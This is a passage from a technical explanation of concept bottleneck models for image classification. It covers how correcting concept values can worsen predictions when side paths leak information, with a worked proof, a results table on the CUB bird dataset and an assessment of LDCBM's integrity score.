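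Class-level concepts create the opposite problem, in which the value that helps the label predictor is false. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few photographs show white underparts. Because the label predictor learned from majority labels, it may identify the species correctly only when "black underparts" is marked true. A user who enters what the photograph shows can therefore make a correct prediction wrong. When Shin and colleagues trained and tested without the majority vote, correcting concepts at random or by uncertainty did not reduce the species error. Even correcting the largest concept errors began to increase it after about ten concepts.

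Side paths are another source of harm because they stay fixed during an intervention. Koh and colleagues point out that we cannot cleanly change one concept in a model with a side path, since the side path may carry information about the same concept. A gradient with respect to the concept has the same limitation.

Verghese and colleagues define *intervention harm* as the rise in expected loss when someone sets a group of concepts to their true values while the side path keeps its old signal. For a fixed way of choosing corrections, this is intervenability with the sign reversed. The two conditions for benign leakage are that the side path holds the label information missing from the concepts and that each concept's own information stays in its value. They prove that a model can meet the second condition exactly and the first as closely as we like, while correcting its concept raises the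 expected squared error by any amount we choose.

The proof uses one known concept C and one unknown factor U, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is Y = C + bU, where b > 1. The encoder's value for C, written Ĉ, is wrong with probability p. The side path carries Z, which is 1 if Ĉ and U differ and 0 otherwise. The label predictor can therefore recover U by comparing Ĉ with Z, and it outputs Ĉ + b × (the recovered U).

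If b = 3 and C and U are both 1, the true label is 4. Suppose the encoder wrongly gives Ĉ = 0, so Z = 1. The predictor correctly recovers U = 1 and outputs 3, an error of 1. If a user then corrects Ĉ to 1, Z stays at 1. Because Ĉ and Z now match, the predictor wrongly infers U = 0 and outputs 1, which raises the error to 3. Over all cases, the expected squared error rises from p to b²p, which has no upper limit because b can be arbitrarily large. The first condition fails only by an amount that depends on p and shrinks to zero as the encoder's mistakes become rarer.

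A gradient would have predicted this fall. We can write the comparison as Ĉ + Z − 2ĈZ, which is 1 if Ĉ and Z differ and 0 if they match. The derivative of the output with respect to Ĉ is 1 + 3(1 − 2Z). When Z = 1, this is −2, which equals the change in the output from 3 to 1. The gradient cannot show that the fall is harmful, because that depends on the true label.

To see how common such harm is, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from CUB's 312 attributes and trained models with side paths on each set. They corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders and counted an order as harmful if the loss at any point exceeded its value before the first correction.

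| Training | Harm after all 50 corrections | Average worst harm along the way | Harmful orders | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 0.0198 | – | – | 77.94% |
| Loss after all corrections added | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.21% |
| Penalty on each harmful step also added | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.11% |

Espinosa Zarlenga proposed the loss in the second row. With it, correcting every concept helped slightly, but a user who stopped partway could still end up worse off. The extra penalty in the third row applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss, and it greatly reduced this harm with almost no change in accuracy. The 91.2% includes even tiny increases, so it overstates how often a user would notice a difference. Verghese and colleagues also tested all 120 possible orders of correction on artificial data with five known concepts, and 84% were harmful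 without the added loss or penalty. Correcting every concept did more harm when the missing concepts mattered more to the label.

Correcting only some of the concepts can also worsen predictions in a model without a side path, because it can create combinations that never occur in the data, such as a yellow belly without a yellow breast.

### Testing both directions on trained models

Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, entered true and wrong concept values in trained models. They expected that if a model predicts the label through its concepts, true values would improve its predictions and wrong values would worsen them. A model that bypasses its concepts should respond weakly to both.

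The paper that introduced LDCBM compares it with a standard concept bottleneck model and a concept embedding model on images of birds, animals and faces. LDCBM is a standard model with an extra training term that groups the encoder's image filters by how similarly they respond. An *integrity score* measures how well each group serves a single concept and how fully a concept's filters fall into one group. On CUB, the bird dataset, the score was 0.617 for LDCBM, 0.500 for the standard model and 0.362 for the embedding model.

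When the concepts were set to their true values on CUB, LDCBM gained more species accuracy than the embedding model and nearly as much as the standard model. It also lost more accuracy than the embedding model when every concept was set wrong. The pattern was similar on the other two datasets. Huang and colleagues associate higher integrity with a stronger response to these changes, and argue that the larger loss with wrong values suggests LDCBM bypasses the concepts less.

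The comparison with the standard model fits this less well. LDCBM had the higher integrity score on all three datasets, but its accuracy gain from true concept values only approached the standard model's. On CUB, this could be partly because the standard model started at 65.3% accuracy and LDCBM at 68.7%, so the standard model had more room to improve. Each curve also comes from a single training run. Huang and colleagues describe the result as responsiveness, not as a direct measurement of leakage.

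The goldfinch and crow model identifies both species correctly before any intervention. If we set "black wing" to the wrong value of 0 for every bird, it classifies them all as crows, and if we set it to the true value of 1, it classifies them all as goldfinches. Either way, its accuracy falls to 50% if the species are equally common. Both interventions strongly affect the predictions, but only the fall in accuracy with true values reveals the leak.
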